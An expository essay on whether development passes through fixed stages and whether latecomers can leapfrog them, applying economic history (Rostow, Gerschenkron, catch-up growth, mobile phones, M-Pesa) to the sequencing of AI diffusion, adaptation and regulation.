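# Stages and Leapfrogging in the Transition to Transformative AI

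## What is a stage model, and what would it mean to skip a stage?

A stage model is a theory that development passes through a fixed series of phases, each necessary for the next. In the best-known example, *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) described economies as moving from traditional society through the preconditions for take-off, take-off and the drive to maturity to an age of high mass consumption. Plans for governing AI are often based on a shorter series, in which AI spreads, society adapts, and regulation follows.

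If a series of stages is fixed, a poor country has to build most of what rich countries built before it can gain much from AI, and a government has to wait for experience with AI before it can write sensible rules. If the series is loose, neither conclusion holds. People who argue about this often mean different things by "stage", "skip" and several other words.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it in roughly this way for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and added a more detailed definition. Under the detailed definition, AI would qualify if, for instance, it could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and for about what a human worker costs. It need not resemble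 a human mind or be good at everything. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or either world war.

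Other writers grade AI by the size of its effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines three levels, from change within one sector, such as education or warfare, up to change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and adds that AI will not necessarily pass through each of them. The levels measure size, so they don't imply that one must come before another.

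A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, has uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The last feature matters most for latecomers. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which set out these features, describes it as progress in the technology making research more productive in the industries that use it. Much of the benefit therefore depends on inventions that people in those industries have yet to make. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies AI as a general-purpose technology.

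A technology's complements are the things it needs to be useful, such as electricity, skills, data and working institutions. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity. An AI tutor is of little use in those schools. Missing complements also hold back richer countries, but later in the transition. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by the economist Ben Jones in which innovation would still be limited by physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results, even with unlimited machine intelligence.

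Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of a particular AI ability, through a population. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places it in a chain of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails, gets into a company's files, and sells military secrets from them to a foreign state. Diffusion in this chain means only that the model is available. Many people never use a tool they have access to, so a country can have wide diffusion but little use.

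Adaptation covers the changes a society makes to benefit from a technology and to withstand its harms. Bernardi and colleagues concentrate on the harms, and they take as given which AI abilities exist and how far they have spread. A society can then make harmful use harder (a company keeps its staff's contact details private), stop it from succeeding (it trains staff to spot fake emails), or limit the damage afterwards (it has planted false documents among the real ones). It can do these things after a harm appears or in anticipation of it, which matters for any claim that adaptation must come after diffusion. The World Bank uses "adapt" to mean adjusting AI tools to local languages, data and ways of working. "Local tailoring" is a less confusing name for that.

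Regulation means binding rules that a government makes and enforces, as opposed to standards that companies follow by choice. It overlaps with diffusion and adaptation, although the governance sequence treats the three as separate steps. A rule about who may have access to a model affects diffusion. A speed limit is a regulation, and Bernardi and colleagues cite it as part of how Britain adapted to the car.

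### The assumed sequence

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a clear early version of the sequence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) The company wrote that it releases successively stronger systems because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, to adapt the economy, and "to put regulation in place".

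In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI made its policy advice depend on how AI develops. If AI turns out to be a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society will have a chance to adapt and conventional policy should work. AI at about the level of late 2025 should therefore "diffuse everywhere", with little new regulation. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, society will struggle to adapt in the usual way, and typical regulation will not do much to help. Less than a year later, OpenAI wanted rules sooner. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements for the most capable systems before their abilities outpace the institutions that govern them.

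The World Bank recommends a milder version of the sequence to developing countries, in which they start with voluntary industry standards, use existing laws against harms that markets do not prevent, and develop flexible AI rules along the way. None of these documents argues that regulation has to come last. The order they propose seems to rest on a guess about how much time there will be, and on the reasonable idea that lawmakers write better rules when they know what they are regulating.

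### Four claims inside "fixed stages"

Someone who believes in fixed stages may believe up to four things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others untouched.

The strongest claim is that each stage is a prerequisite for the next. A single country that reached a later stage without the earlier one would count against it, but one would need to check whether that country got the earlier stage's product from somewhere else. If a country builds railways with imported steel, then making steel is not a prerequisite for building railways, but having steel may still be.

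Another claim is that the order of the stages never varies. A single country that went through the same stages in a different order would refute it. But even if every country has followed the same order, the earlier stages may not be prerequisites for the later ones. Telephone lines were not a prerequisite for mobile networks, but rich countries all laid them first because the mobile phone had not yet been invented.

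The pace claim is that each stage takes about the same time everywhere. It is the easiest claim to check because it requires only dates for two countries. *Compressed Development* (Whittaker, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) puts Britain's development at a century and a half and Japan's at fifty years, with later developers faster still. These figures cover the whole course of development, so they don't show whether the stages got shorter, overlapped or partly dropped out, but they do rule out a fixed series of stages that each take a fixed time. A government that expects to have as many years to get used to AI as it had with the car is relying on the pace claim, even though the claim looks too crude for anyone to defend.

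The remaining claim is that all countries end in the same place. This is hard to test, because a country that looks different today may simply not have arrived yet. The evidence against it would be countries that stay different long after their growth has settled down. Whittaker and colleagues cite one possible counterexample. The share of workers in manufacturing rises and then falls as countries grow richer. It once began to fall at an income of almost $10,000 a head, but in some countries it now does so at about $3,000. The early decline alone doesn't show whether these countries are heading somewhere new or reaching the same place by a worse route.

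The most common mistake is to conclude from a country's rapid development that some stages can be skipped. Japan's fifty years of development are good evidence that the process can go faster, but on their own they are no evidence that any part of it is unnecessary.

### Five ways to depart from a sequence

Skipping a step means going without it and putting nothing in its place, whereas substituting for it means getting what it would have supplied from another source. In the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's account, German banks provided such a substitute when they directed scarce capital into industry. Much of what people call skipping is substitution, as when a mobile mast provides the connection that a telephone line would have.

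A country compresses a step when it completes it in less time, and overlaps two steps when it starts the second before finishing the first. These often occur together, but they put different strains on a government. Whittaker and colleagues studied recently industrialised economies in which workers leave farms for factories and then factories for services within two or three years, so the state faces the problems of an industrialising country and a de-industrialising one at once. They conclude that stages now tend to occur "simultaneously rather than sequentially".

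Reversing the order is rarer. Whittaker and colleagues quote the stage theorist Ozawa as saying that India "plunged first into the most advanced stage of growth", the internet-based one, and was strengthening its heavy industry afterwards. Ozawa still predicted that India would follow the usual sequence of stages, and Whittaker and colleagues think he abandoned his insight by doing so.

Leapfrogging means going straight to a newer technology without first building the older one it replaced elsewhere. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, distinguishes a path, the whole trajectory of a technology, from the stages along it. A latecomer firm can follow the path and buy old technology cheaply, skip a stage by going directly to the generation that the leaders now use, or create a path by adopting an emerging generation before the leaders do. Creating a path carries the risk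 that the new technology is still unreliable and expensive. Lee counts both skipping a stage and creating a path as leapfrogging, although a firm that creates a path isn't skipping a stage on someone else's.

Lee also argues that both require a firm to already have absorptive capability, the ability to take in and use knowledge that others produced, and that firms far behind should build it before they try to leap. Lee's wider theory is itself a fairly demanding stage model, in which leapfrogging comes last, after late entry and several detours through which a country builds up its abilities.

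### When a step cannot be skipped

A step is unskippable only if a later step needs its output and nothing else can supply that output. For example, a clinic that wants to use AI to read X-rays can't do without electricity, but it can skip connecting to the national grid if solar panels or a diesel generator can supply the power.

In practice, most steps have several outputs, and people tend to count only one. A software company that gives its junior programmers' work to AI still gets the code, but it may not get the experienced programmers whom that work would have trained, and it may not notice for years. The World Bank lists this loss of learning on the job among AI's risks.

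For the governance sequence, the result of the test depends on what regulation needs from a period of widespread use, which is most obviously knowledge of how the technology causes harm. Regulation does not have to wait if safety tests before release, or another country's experience, can supply enough of that knowledge, but it does if only widespread use reveals the important harms.

### Steps in series and in parallel

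How much time a departure saves depends on how the steps connect. Project planners work this out by linking each activity to those it depends on. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, includes this in its *Ten Best Practices* for schedules because a predecessor "must start or finish before its successor". Whether the predecessor must finish or only start makes a large difference to the time saved.

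Suppose AI takes 10 years to spread through a country, society takes 6 years to adapt, and lawmakers take 4 years to write rules and bring them into force. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Arrangement of the three steps (invented numbers) | Total | When the rules are complete |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 20 years | 10 years after AI has finished spreading |
| Skip adaptation | 14 years | 4 years after |
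| Substitute a ready-made foreign practice that takes 2 years for the 6 years of adaptation | 16 years | 6 years after |
| Compress adaptation from 6 years to 3 | 17 years | 7 years after |
| Reverse the order: rules, adaptation, spread | 20 years | 16 years before |
| Overlap all three fully | 10 years | 6 years before |
| Overlap, but the rules cannot start until AI has finished spreading | 14 years | 4 years after |

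If the steps happen one after another, the total time is the sum of their lengths, so cutting a year from any step saves a year overall. If they fully overlap, the total time is the length of the longest step. Halving the time for adaptation then saves nothing, because the country still has to wait for AI to finish spreading.

If work on the rules can't start until AI has finished spreading, those two steps take 14 years together, and adaptation runs alongside them. Society could start adapting as late as year 8 without delaying the finish. Starting that late would be a poor idea, but the total time doesn't reflect that. It also doesn't reflect what is wrong with skipping adaptation altogether, which has the shortest total of the arrangements that keep the steps in series. Total time undervalues reversal, which saves no time but is one of only two arrangements in the table in which the rules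 are ready before AI is everywhere.

The last column is therefore more useful for governance than the total. Suppose AI spreads in 2 years instead of 10, and work on the rules still cannot start until it has finished spreading. The total drops from 14 years to 6, but the country still spends 4 years with AI everywhere and the rules unfinished. Those 4 years are now worse, because adaptation, which used to be complete 4 years before AI finished spreading, is not complete until 4 years after.

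Loosening the link between the steps would help more than speeding them up. If lawmakers need only the first 2 years of evidence rather than all 10, they can finish in year 6 of the original schedule, 4 years before AI has finished spreading. When regulation can be finished therefore depends largely on whether lawmakers must wait for AI to finish spreading or only for it to start.

These estimates assume that the length of each step doesn't depend on the others, which is optimistic. Whittaker and colleagues use the term "policy stretch" for what happens when a state has to deal with several stages at once with the same officials and budget. If full overlap made every step take 50% longer, the hypothetical transition would last 15 years instead of 10. If it doubled the length of every step, the total would be back at 20 years.

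## Did later industrialisers pass through the same stages as Britain?

Rostow's theory is a good test of the idea of fixed stages because it gave dates for the stages and a figure for one of them, which other economists could check. In this scheme Britain went first, and France, Germany, Japan and other countries later repeated its course. Few of them matched the most important figure, and Britain didn't either.

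### Rostow's dates and the investment test

In Rostow's traditional society, at least three-quarters of the workforce produces food. Output per head is limited because nobody regularly applies science to production. The preconditions for take-off remove that limit. The country improves its transport, raises farm output, and sells natural resources or borrows abroad to pay for imported equipment. It also acquires a national government willing to take some responsibility for these changes. Outside Britain the usual trigger was pressure from a stronger foreign power, and Rostow thought wounded national pride had mattered at least as much as the profit motive.

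The next stage is take-off, which Rostow presented in *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* as a transformation of two or three decades, after which growth is more or less automatic. Then, during the drive to maturity, modern technology spreads from a few industries to most of the economy. The age of high mass consumption begins when cars, household appliances and services start to lead growth.

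Rostow set three conditions for a take-off. Investment had to rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. A few leading industries had to grow very fast and pull others along, as cotton textiles did in Britain, railways in the United States and Germany, and timber and railways in Sweden. And the country needed political and social institutions that could turn a burst of growth into a lasting one. Deaver (1970) explains the percentages in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*. In many countries, investing 5% of income does little more than keep up with population growth, while 10% seems enough for income per head to rise at a satisfactory rate.

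It is hard to say when a country's institutions became good enough, but there are records of investment. The economist Simon Kuznets gathered long-run investment estimates for a number of countries, and Deaver's thesis compares them with Rostow's dates.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 6.5% in 1770–1800 (England and Wales only); 10% in the 1860s |
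| United States | 1843–1860 | No figures before 1869 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | Already 8.4% in the 1850s; 11.6% in the 1870s |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | About 5.5% in the 1860s; 10% in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–1896; 10% only after the First World War |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow's theory predicts |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–1930 |

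Only Canada's investment share fits the pattern well. Britain's poor fit matters most, because the other countries were supposed to follow its path. Britain's share was 4% in the early eighteenth century and did not reach 10% until about 1870. Argentina's share was high for decades before its supposed take-off, then fell below 10% during the Depression, just as the take-off was meant to begin.

Kuznets did not regard this as conclusive. England is the only country with figures from well before its take-off, so Germany could have had a sudden jump in the 1840s that went unrecorded. That explanation doesn't work for Sweden or Japan, where the share was low when the records begin and took about seventy years to reach 10% in Sweden and about thirty in Japan.

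Kuznets also objected to Rostow's definition of the take-off. He thought a stage needs testable features that do not occur together in any other stage, and that the theorist has to explain how it grows out of the one before. Much of what Rostow put in the take-off, such as the transformation of farming, had already happened during the preconditions. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), Kuznets complained that Rostow had not even said how modern growth differs from earlier growth.

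Rostow answered in a later essay, *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*. Critics had treated the rise in investment as the cause of take-off, he wrote, when it was "at least as much the result of prior [sectoral] growth". On this view the leading industries grow first, and their profits then pay for more investment. This is plausible, and it makes the British figures much less of a problem for the theory, but it also removes the theory's best test. If investment can lag the leading industries by decades, a low investment share in 1800 is no evidence against a take-off in 1783, and it's hard to see what evidence would count against one.

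Rostow's dates show one regularity that would favour fixed stages if it held up. He dated Britain's technological maturity to 1850, America's to 1900, Germany's to 1910 and Japan's to 1940, in each case about sixty years after take-off began. Rostow called this an "oddity" and admitted he had no evidence to explain it. The dates are rough, and each interval starts from a take-off that the investment figures mostly fail to confirm. Maturity also meant applying the modern technology of the day to most of a country's resources, and there was far more of it to apply in 1940 than in 1850, so even if Japan did take the same sixty years as Britain, it adopted more technology in that time.

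### Gerschenkron's substitutes

The main rival theory came from the historian Gerschenkron, who thought that industrialising late changes the path a country takes. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) began with Marx's remark that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. He accepted this up to a point, since Germany did in some sense follow England's path, but he rejected the idea that Germany needed everything England had needed.

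On this argument, people in a backward country can see what industry has done for its neighbours, and the wider the gap, the stronger the political pressure to close it. The country can also borrow technology its neighbours already have, which is the advantage of backwardness. AI developers who trail the leaders have a similar opportunity. But by this point the best technology comes in large, expensive plants. The backward country has little capital, which is spread among many people who distrust industry, and few entrepreneurs who could run such a plant.

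English factory owners financed themselves, largely because they could start small. A latecomer that waited for its own factory owners to accumulate as much capital would waste most of the advantage of starting late, so some other institution has to collect the capital and decide where it goes. In Germany, the banks did both. Russia was too poor and had too few entrepreneurs for banks to do this, so the state did it, by force where necessary.

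From this Gerschenkron derived six predictions, which Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, sets out in full. The more backward a country is when it starts:

- the more suddenly its manufacturing takes off, and the faster it grows
- the larger its plants and firms
- the more it concentrates on producers' goods, such as machinery, over consumers' goods
- the harder the squeeze on what its people consume
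- the bigger and more coercive the part played by banks or the state
- the less its farms contribute as a market for industry

Gerschenkron called the sudden burst of growth a "great spurt". It resembles a take-off but covers only manufacturing and mining. It must also continue through an international recession, which rules out temporary booms caused by a good harvest or the trade cycle.

The theory still allows for stages, because the substitutes are temporary and follow one another in a set order. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, lays out the sequence. England's factories financed themselves from the beginning. Germany's did so after a period in which the banks led. Russia's would have done so after a period of state leadership and then one of bank leadership, had the Revolution not intervened. By this account, a very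 backward country passes through more phases of industrial finance than England did, but reaches modern industry faster because it borrows technology.

### How the predictions fared

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, seems to have made the first statistical test of Gerschenkron's predictions. It covered France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Russia and Italy, but not England, which as the pioneer had nobody to borrow from. Barsby measured backwardness in three ways: income per head compared with England's at the same date, the share of workers in farming compared with England's, and how late the spurt began. The three rankings were nearly identical. He then checked whether the more backward countries also ranked higher on the features Gerschenkron had predicted. He lacked data on consumption and plant size, so he could test only manufacturing growth,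 the emphasis on producers' goods, and the growth of farm productivity.

In a prize-winning school essay, *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied...?*, Gardiner (2022) concludes that the European countries fit the theory's predictions on manufacturing growth and producers' goods but not on farm productivity. Matching two of three predictions is a respectable result for such a broad theory, although six countries is a very small sample.

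Two of Barsby's other results make the success harder to interpret. Later countries started their spurts with much less manufacturing output per head, which makes fast growth easier. They also had a larger share of producers' goods before the spurt began, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between that share and lateness. Barsby concluded that latecomers had been gradually adopting modern equipment for some time, rather than in the rush Gerschenkron expected. Part of the predicted pattern therefore existed before the spurt that was supposed to produce it.

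Good himself tested the most famous part of the theory, the role of the banks. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered little in England, a great deal in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and little during the spurts of very backward countries such as Russia. Good compared bank assets with national product in eight countries at the start of each country's spurt and twenty years later. The growth rates of this ratio fit the theory except in France, where it rose by 2.0% a year. It rose by 6.3% a year in Germany and 4.8% in Belgium, compared with 2.4% in England and 1.3% in Russia.

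The size of German banks is evidence against Gerschenkron's argument. After twenty years, bank assets came to 16% of national product in Germany, 23% in Russia, 30% in England and 74% in Sweden. German banks grew quickly because they had been tiny. Good offered two explanations. Banking may have spread across Europe independently of industry, reaching Sweden and Denmark well before industry did, and German banks may merely have been catching up with the demands of German factories. Alternatively, the banks may have mattered because they guided firms, which their size doesn't measure. The second explanation would support Gerschenkron's argument, but it needs evidence about what bankers did. German banks remain a reasonable example of a substitute, though a less secure one than textbooks suggest.

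Outside Europe the theory did worse. Gerschenkron had warned against extending it there, and by Gardiner's account Barsby tried in 1973 and concluded that it could not be done. Gardiner repeated the exercise for China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia, with the United States as the yardstick, and found no consistent relationship. The data are rough and the starting dates debatable, but the contrast between China and India is too large to dismiss. They came out as the two most backward countries when their spurts began, in 1980 and 1982 on Gardiner's dating, yet over the following decade China had the fastest manufacturing growth of the five and India the slowest. Gardiner attributes India's slow growth to reforms that opened up much of the economy but left old restrictions on industry in place.

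Fishlow (2003), a former student of Gerschenkron, judges his theory more favourably in *Alexander Gerschenkron*. Fishlow thinks it has done better than Rostow's because it predicts that countries with different starting points will develop differently, but he lists some serious gaps. Gerschenkron built the theory around successes and treated Austria, the one clear failure he studied, as a side issue. He also paid too little attention to the domestic groups that fight for control of an interventionist state. This matters because a state strong enough to make up for missing capital can also direct capital to the groups it favours.

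Many governments tried the remedy after 1945. Lin describes how they kept out imports, held down interest rates and directed capital into heavy industry, with measures much like those of the most backward European countries a century earlier. Typically, investment drove fast growth for a period, followed by long stagnation and frequent crises. Lin argues that this happened because they copied the capital-intensive industries of rich countries instead of starting with industries suited to the resources they had. Whether or not he is right, a substitute for private capital evidently isn't enough on its own.

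### Faster catch-up, for the countries that manage it

Gerschenkron's broadest prediction, that latecomers can grow faster than the pioneers did, has held up much better. In *Barriers to Riches* (2000), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott compared how long countries took to double their income per head from roughly a tenth of the mid-1980s American level. Countries that reached that starting point before 1950 typically took about 45 years, while those that reached it after 1950 took about 15.

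Lin's figures, which come from a separate historical database, are consistent with this. South Korea's income per head rose from 9% of the American level in 1950 to 63% in 2008. American income grew by about 2% a year over that period, so South Korean income doubled roughly every 13 years. China's income per head rose from 6% of the American level in 1980 to 22% in 2008, doubling every ten or eleven years. Both countries grew much faster than Britain did during its industrial revolution, presumably in part because new technology now reaches poorer countries sooner after its invention.

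But only countries that have doubled their income have a doubling time, so the comparison shows how fast countries catch up when they do, and not how often they do, which is more discouraging. By Lin's count, only 28 economies narrowed their income gap with the United States by more than ten percentage points between 1950 and 2008. Twelve were in Western Europe and eight in East Asia, and several of the others were small oil producers. The share of countries with a tenth or less of American income stayed near 40%. Fifteen countries fell back by at least ten points, among them Argentina, which dropped from 52% of the American level to 35%, and Venezuela, which dropped from 78% to 34%. Lin's data stop in 2008, and he notes that growth in China and other emerging economies had begun to change the picture after 2000. Even so, if backwardness were an advantage in itself, the poorest countries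 should have grown fastest throughout the period.

Moses Abramovitz gave the standard explanation in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). A country that is behind in technology has the potential to grow quickly, but it also needs what Abramovitz called social capability, meaning education, technical skill, and political, commercial and financial institutions that can organise large businesses. The countries best placed to catch up are behind in technology but not in social capability. Western Europe and Japan after 1945 were the obvious examples, with war-damaged factories and old equipment but well-schooled workforces and long experience of industry.

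Social capability closely resembles Rostow's preconditions. Rostow called an effective national state "almost universally" a necessary condition for take-off, and Abramovitz would probably have agreed. But Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew quite what social capability was or how to measure it, and he used years of schooling as a rough proxy. Without an independent measure, researchers can end up inferring a country's social capability from the fact that it caught up. The concept is more useful when they can identify in advance what a country lacks, such as managers who have run a large plant, and then ask whether foreign firms or training abroad could supply it.

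### Industry that peaks early

Poor countries do seem to catch up in formal manufacturing, meaning registered factories rather than small workshops. The economist Rodrik found that labour productivity in this sector grows faster the further an industry starts behind the leaders, whatever the country's location or policies. Whole economies show no such tendency, and one likely reason is that formal factories employ only a small share of workers in poor countries. A country could therefore catch up by moving people out of farming and into factories, as South Korea did.

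The route through manufacturing has narrowed. Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) tracked the share of workers in manufacturing in 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. In the more recent cases, the share peaked at a lower level and earlier in the country's development. Countries that industrialised after 1990 reached the peak at about 40% of the income at which earlier industrialisers had. They then move into services without having built much industry. Whittaker and colleagues also reported an early decline, although the two studies measure slightly different things.

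Rodrik attributes the trend in poorer countries mainly to trade. Technology in rich countries and competition from Asia pushed down the world price of manufactured goods, and manufacturing shrank in countries that opened their markets without being strong exporters. Latin America was hit hard. Asian countries and successful exporters of manufactures largely escaped, so the trend doesn't affect every latecomer. Manufacturing employment can also fall without industry failing, since modern factories need fewer people for the same output, but in the countries that were hit hardest, manufacturing's share of output fell too.

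The main harm from skipping industrialisation is lost growth. Factories can employ many workers with little schooling and sell abroad when customers at home are poor. Few services do both. Software and banking pay well but need educated staff, while street trading and small shops will take anyone and offer little scope for raising productivity. A country whose farm workers go straight into such low-productivity services has skipped a stage, in the sense that it never had a large industrial workforce, and it is usually worse off for it. Its experience is poor evidence that the stage was unnecessary, but it doesn't prove the stage was necessary either, since weak schools or bad government might have kept both industry and services unproductive.

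### What happens to the four claims

The evidence is clearest against the claim about pace. Typical doubling times fell from about 45 years to 15, which rules out stages of fixed length, even if one sets aside the countries that never took off. Rostow's figure of sixty years from take-off to maturity is the only evidence for a fixed length, and it is weak for the reasons given above.

The claim that the stages always come in the same order is also wrong, at least in any detailed form. Sweden and Denmark had large banking systems before their industrial spurts, while Germany's grew during its own. Argentina invested heavily for decades before the date Rostow gave for its take-off. Later European industrialisers were making machinery in quantity before their manufacturing boomed, and some countries have moved into services with hardly any industry. The evidence fits a coarser order much better,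 in which a country has to move people out of low-productivity farming before it can become rich. The only clear exceptions in the studies here are small oil states, such as Equatorial Guinea, which grew rich without first making that shift.

The evidence on prerequisites is mixed. Later industrialisers did not need everything on Britain's list. Factories did not need to finance themselves, and countries began to industrialise while investing well under 10% of income. In Germany and Russia, substitutes replaced at least some of the missing prerequisites. But the post-war failures suggest that a government can't count on replacing all of them at once, and no one has shown that borrowed money or technology can make up for a state that does not function or a workforce that cannot read. No one has refuted the weaker claim that industrialisation requires some social capability, partly because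 the idea of social capability is too vague to refute.

Rostow thought that a mature economy could choose between welfare, private consumption and power abroad, and that some mature societies would be richer than others, so he did not quite claim that all countries end in the same place. Anyone who does claim this has to explain why about 40% of countries remained at a tenth or less of American income for so long. The usual answer is that these countries haven't yet started, which data up to 2008 cannot rule out. Argentina is harder to explain because it did start, got halfway to the American level and then went backwards.

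## When did leapfrogging work, and what could not be skipped?

An industrialising economy adopts hundreds of technologies at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a latecomer skipped. Single technologies are easier to follow. Companies, aid agencies and campaigners have at various times expected poor countries to leapfrog, and their hopes largely came true for mobile phones and mobile money. Their hopes for efficient energy use failed in the form that economists tested, and those for school laptops failed outright.

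### Mobile phones

In 2000 Nigeria had about 553,000 landlines for 122 million people. According to ISS African Futures' *Leapfrogging*, it now has only about twice as many, or 0.6 for every 100 people, compared with 91 mobile subscriptions. This is leapfrogging in the strict sense, because the country never built the older network. Subscriptions overstate the number of users because many people have more than one, but a World Bank survey, *The Global Findex Database 2025*, found that 84% of Nigerian adults owned a mobile phone in 2024.

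Nigerians did without a wire to every house, and also without phone bills. Phone companies in rich countries mostly billed customers after they had made their calls, which only works if the company can find the customers and make them pay. In Kenya and most other countries, people instead bought scratch cards with a code that added credit to the phone, so small shops took the place of a billing department. Prepayment was a substitute in Gerschenkron's sense, as German banks were, but it cost much less.

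People did not need electricity at home to use a mobile phone either. Only about 54% of Africans had it in 2019, and ISS African Futures reports that more Africans could use a mobile phone than had electricity or decent sanitation. A phone uses so little electricity that its owner can pay a shopkeeper to charge it.

But mobile phones still needed a network, and private companies built much of it after equipment prices in Africa fell by nearly 60% in the late 1990s. Sub-Saharan Africa skipped landlines for calls and text messages, but mobile has not replaced much of the internet service that later ran over the same lines. Businesses generally need the speed and reliability of fibre, which Africa still lacks. Only 38% of Nigerian adults had used the internet in the three months before the 2024 survey. *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* (Mousa, 2026) attributes this partly to cost, since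 the cheapest internet-capable device costs about 99% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa.

### How M-Pesa works

In March 2007, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) reports that only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account in 2006, and that there were 1.5 bank branches per 100,000 people. Nearly 30% had a mobile phone, and some already used it to send money. A worker in Nairobi would buy airtime and send it to a relative, who sold it to a neighbour for cash, usually at a small discount.

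M-Pesa turned this into a business. A customer gives cash to an agent, typically a shop or petrol station that earns commission, and the agent transfers the same amount of electronic money to the customer's phone. The customer sends it by text to a recipient, who exchanges it for cash at a nearby agent. Agents have to put in their own money before they start, so nobody is lending to them. They can still run out of cash or electronic money, and customers complained about this.

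The cash matching M-Pesa balances sits in a trust account at a commercial bank. Ndung'u (2017), a former governor of Kenya's central bank, explains in *M-Pesa* that Safaricom could not touch this money, and that Safaricom's creditors could not have claimed it if the company had gone bankrupt. The balances earned no interest, and the service made no loans.

Kenya skipped a dense network of bank branches, but it still needed banks to hold the trust money and supply the agents with cash. Some banks complained about the expense of stocking remote branches with cash for agents to collect. The service also needed many agents. By 2014 there were 110,000, compared with about 2,700 cash machines in the country.

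Many M-Pesa customers only postponed getting a bank account. M-Shwari, a bank account that people open on their phones through M-Pesa, started in 2012 and had more than 14 million customers by January 2016. It offered small loans based on customers' payment and savings records instead of collateral. These customers got a way to make payments before they got a bank account, the reverse of the usual order.

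### Where the 194,000 households come from

The best-known estimate of M-Pesa's effect is that it lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty (less than $1.25 per person a day). It comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). In earlier work, Suri and Jack had found that a job loss or crop failure cut consumption by about 7% in households without access to M-Pesa, but hardly at all in households with access, because relatives sent money. In the 2016 study, they tested whether access also made people better off in the longer run.

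Suri and Jack compared households by how many agents opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. They did not compare users with non-users because people who sign up early may be richer or more enterprising. The comparison is fair only if agents did not tend to open in places that were about to prosper anyway. Safaricom had more applications from would-be agents than it could assess. Outside Nairobi it also had little idea where the applicants were, so it probably did not select them by location. The growth in agents was also unrelated to households' circumstances in 2008, or to food consumption in a separate 2007 survey of rural areas.

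They first surveyed 3,000 households in 2008, and in 2014 they managed to interview 1,608 of them. Their main equation was:

y = α + βΔA + φX + γ + ε

y is the outcome for a household in 2014, such as whether it was in extreme poverty, and ΔA is the number of agents it gained nearby. X covers the age and sex of the head of the household. γ is a separate constant for each locality, so the equation compares households with others in the same area, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β, the number of interest, is the effect of one more agent.

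For extreme poverty β was −0.007, so each extra agent lowered a household's chance of being extremely poor by 0.7 percentage points. The average household gained 4.7 agents, for a total reduction of about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack multiplied this by the number of households in Kenya, excluding Nairobi and the sparsely populated north, then subtracted another 17% for households they had lost track of. Their result of 194,000 households implies a base of about 5.9 million after these deductions.

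They describe the figure as a lower bound. The multiplication does give a lower bound if β is right, but β could be too high. The first survey was a year and a half after M-Pesa started, so there is no baseline from before the launch. Outside Nairobi, 35% of households dropped out of the survey over the six years, although the poverty results held up in areas with fewer losses. More worryingly, when they measured the growth in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014, the estimate for all households was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Only households headed by women showed a clear gain.

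The study's most convincing result is for households headed by women. Those that gained six agents had consumption about 18.5% higher in 2014 than those that gained none. The estimate that 185,000 women moved into business or retail is weaker, because the effect is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* recommends care with any observational study that makes causal claims, which seems right here. M-Pesa probably did reduce poverty, especially among households headed by women, but the figure of 194,000 households is a rough estimate. It also includes the effect of banking services that followed M-Pesa's agents into the same areas.

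### Supervision first, detailed rules later

Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya about M-Pesa in August 2006, and the bank spent about six months on the proposal. Under Kenyan law, banking involved taking deposits and lending or investing the money. M-Pesa did not lend customers' money, so the central bank's lawyers decided it was not banking. The central bank had no clear authority over money transfers by companies that weren't banks, and it decided not to interfere. Safaricom wanted a firmer assurance, and in February 2007 it got a short letter of no objection.

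The letter required Safaricom to protect customers from fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators and obey existing law. The central bank also limited the size of transactions. A consultancy checked the system's security, but it had also developed the software.

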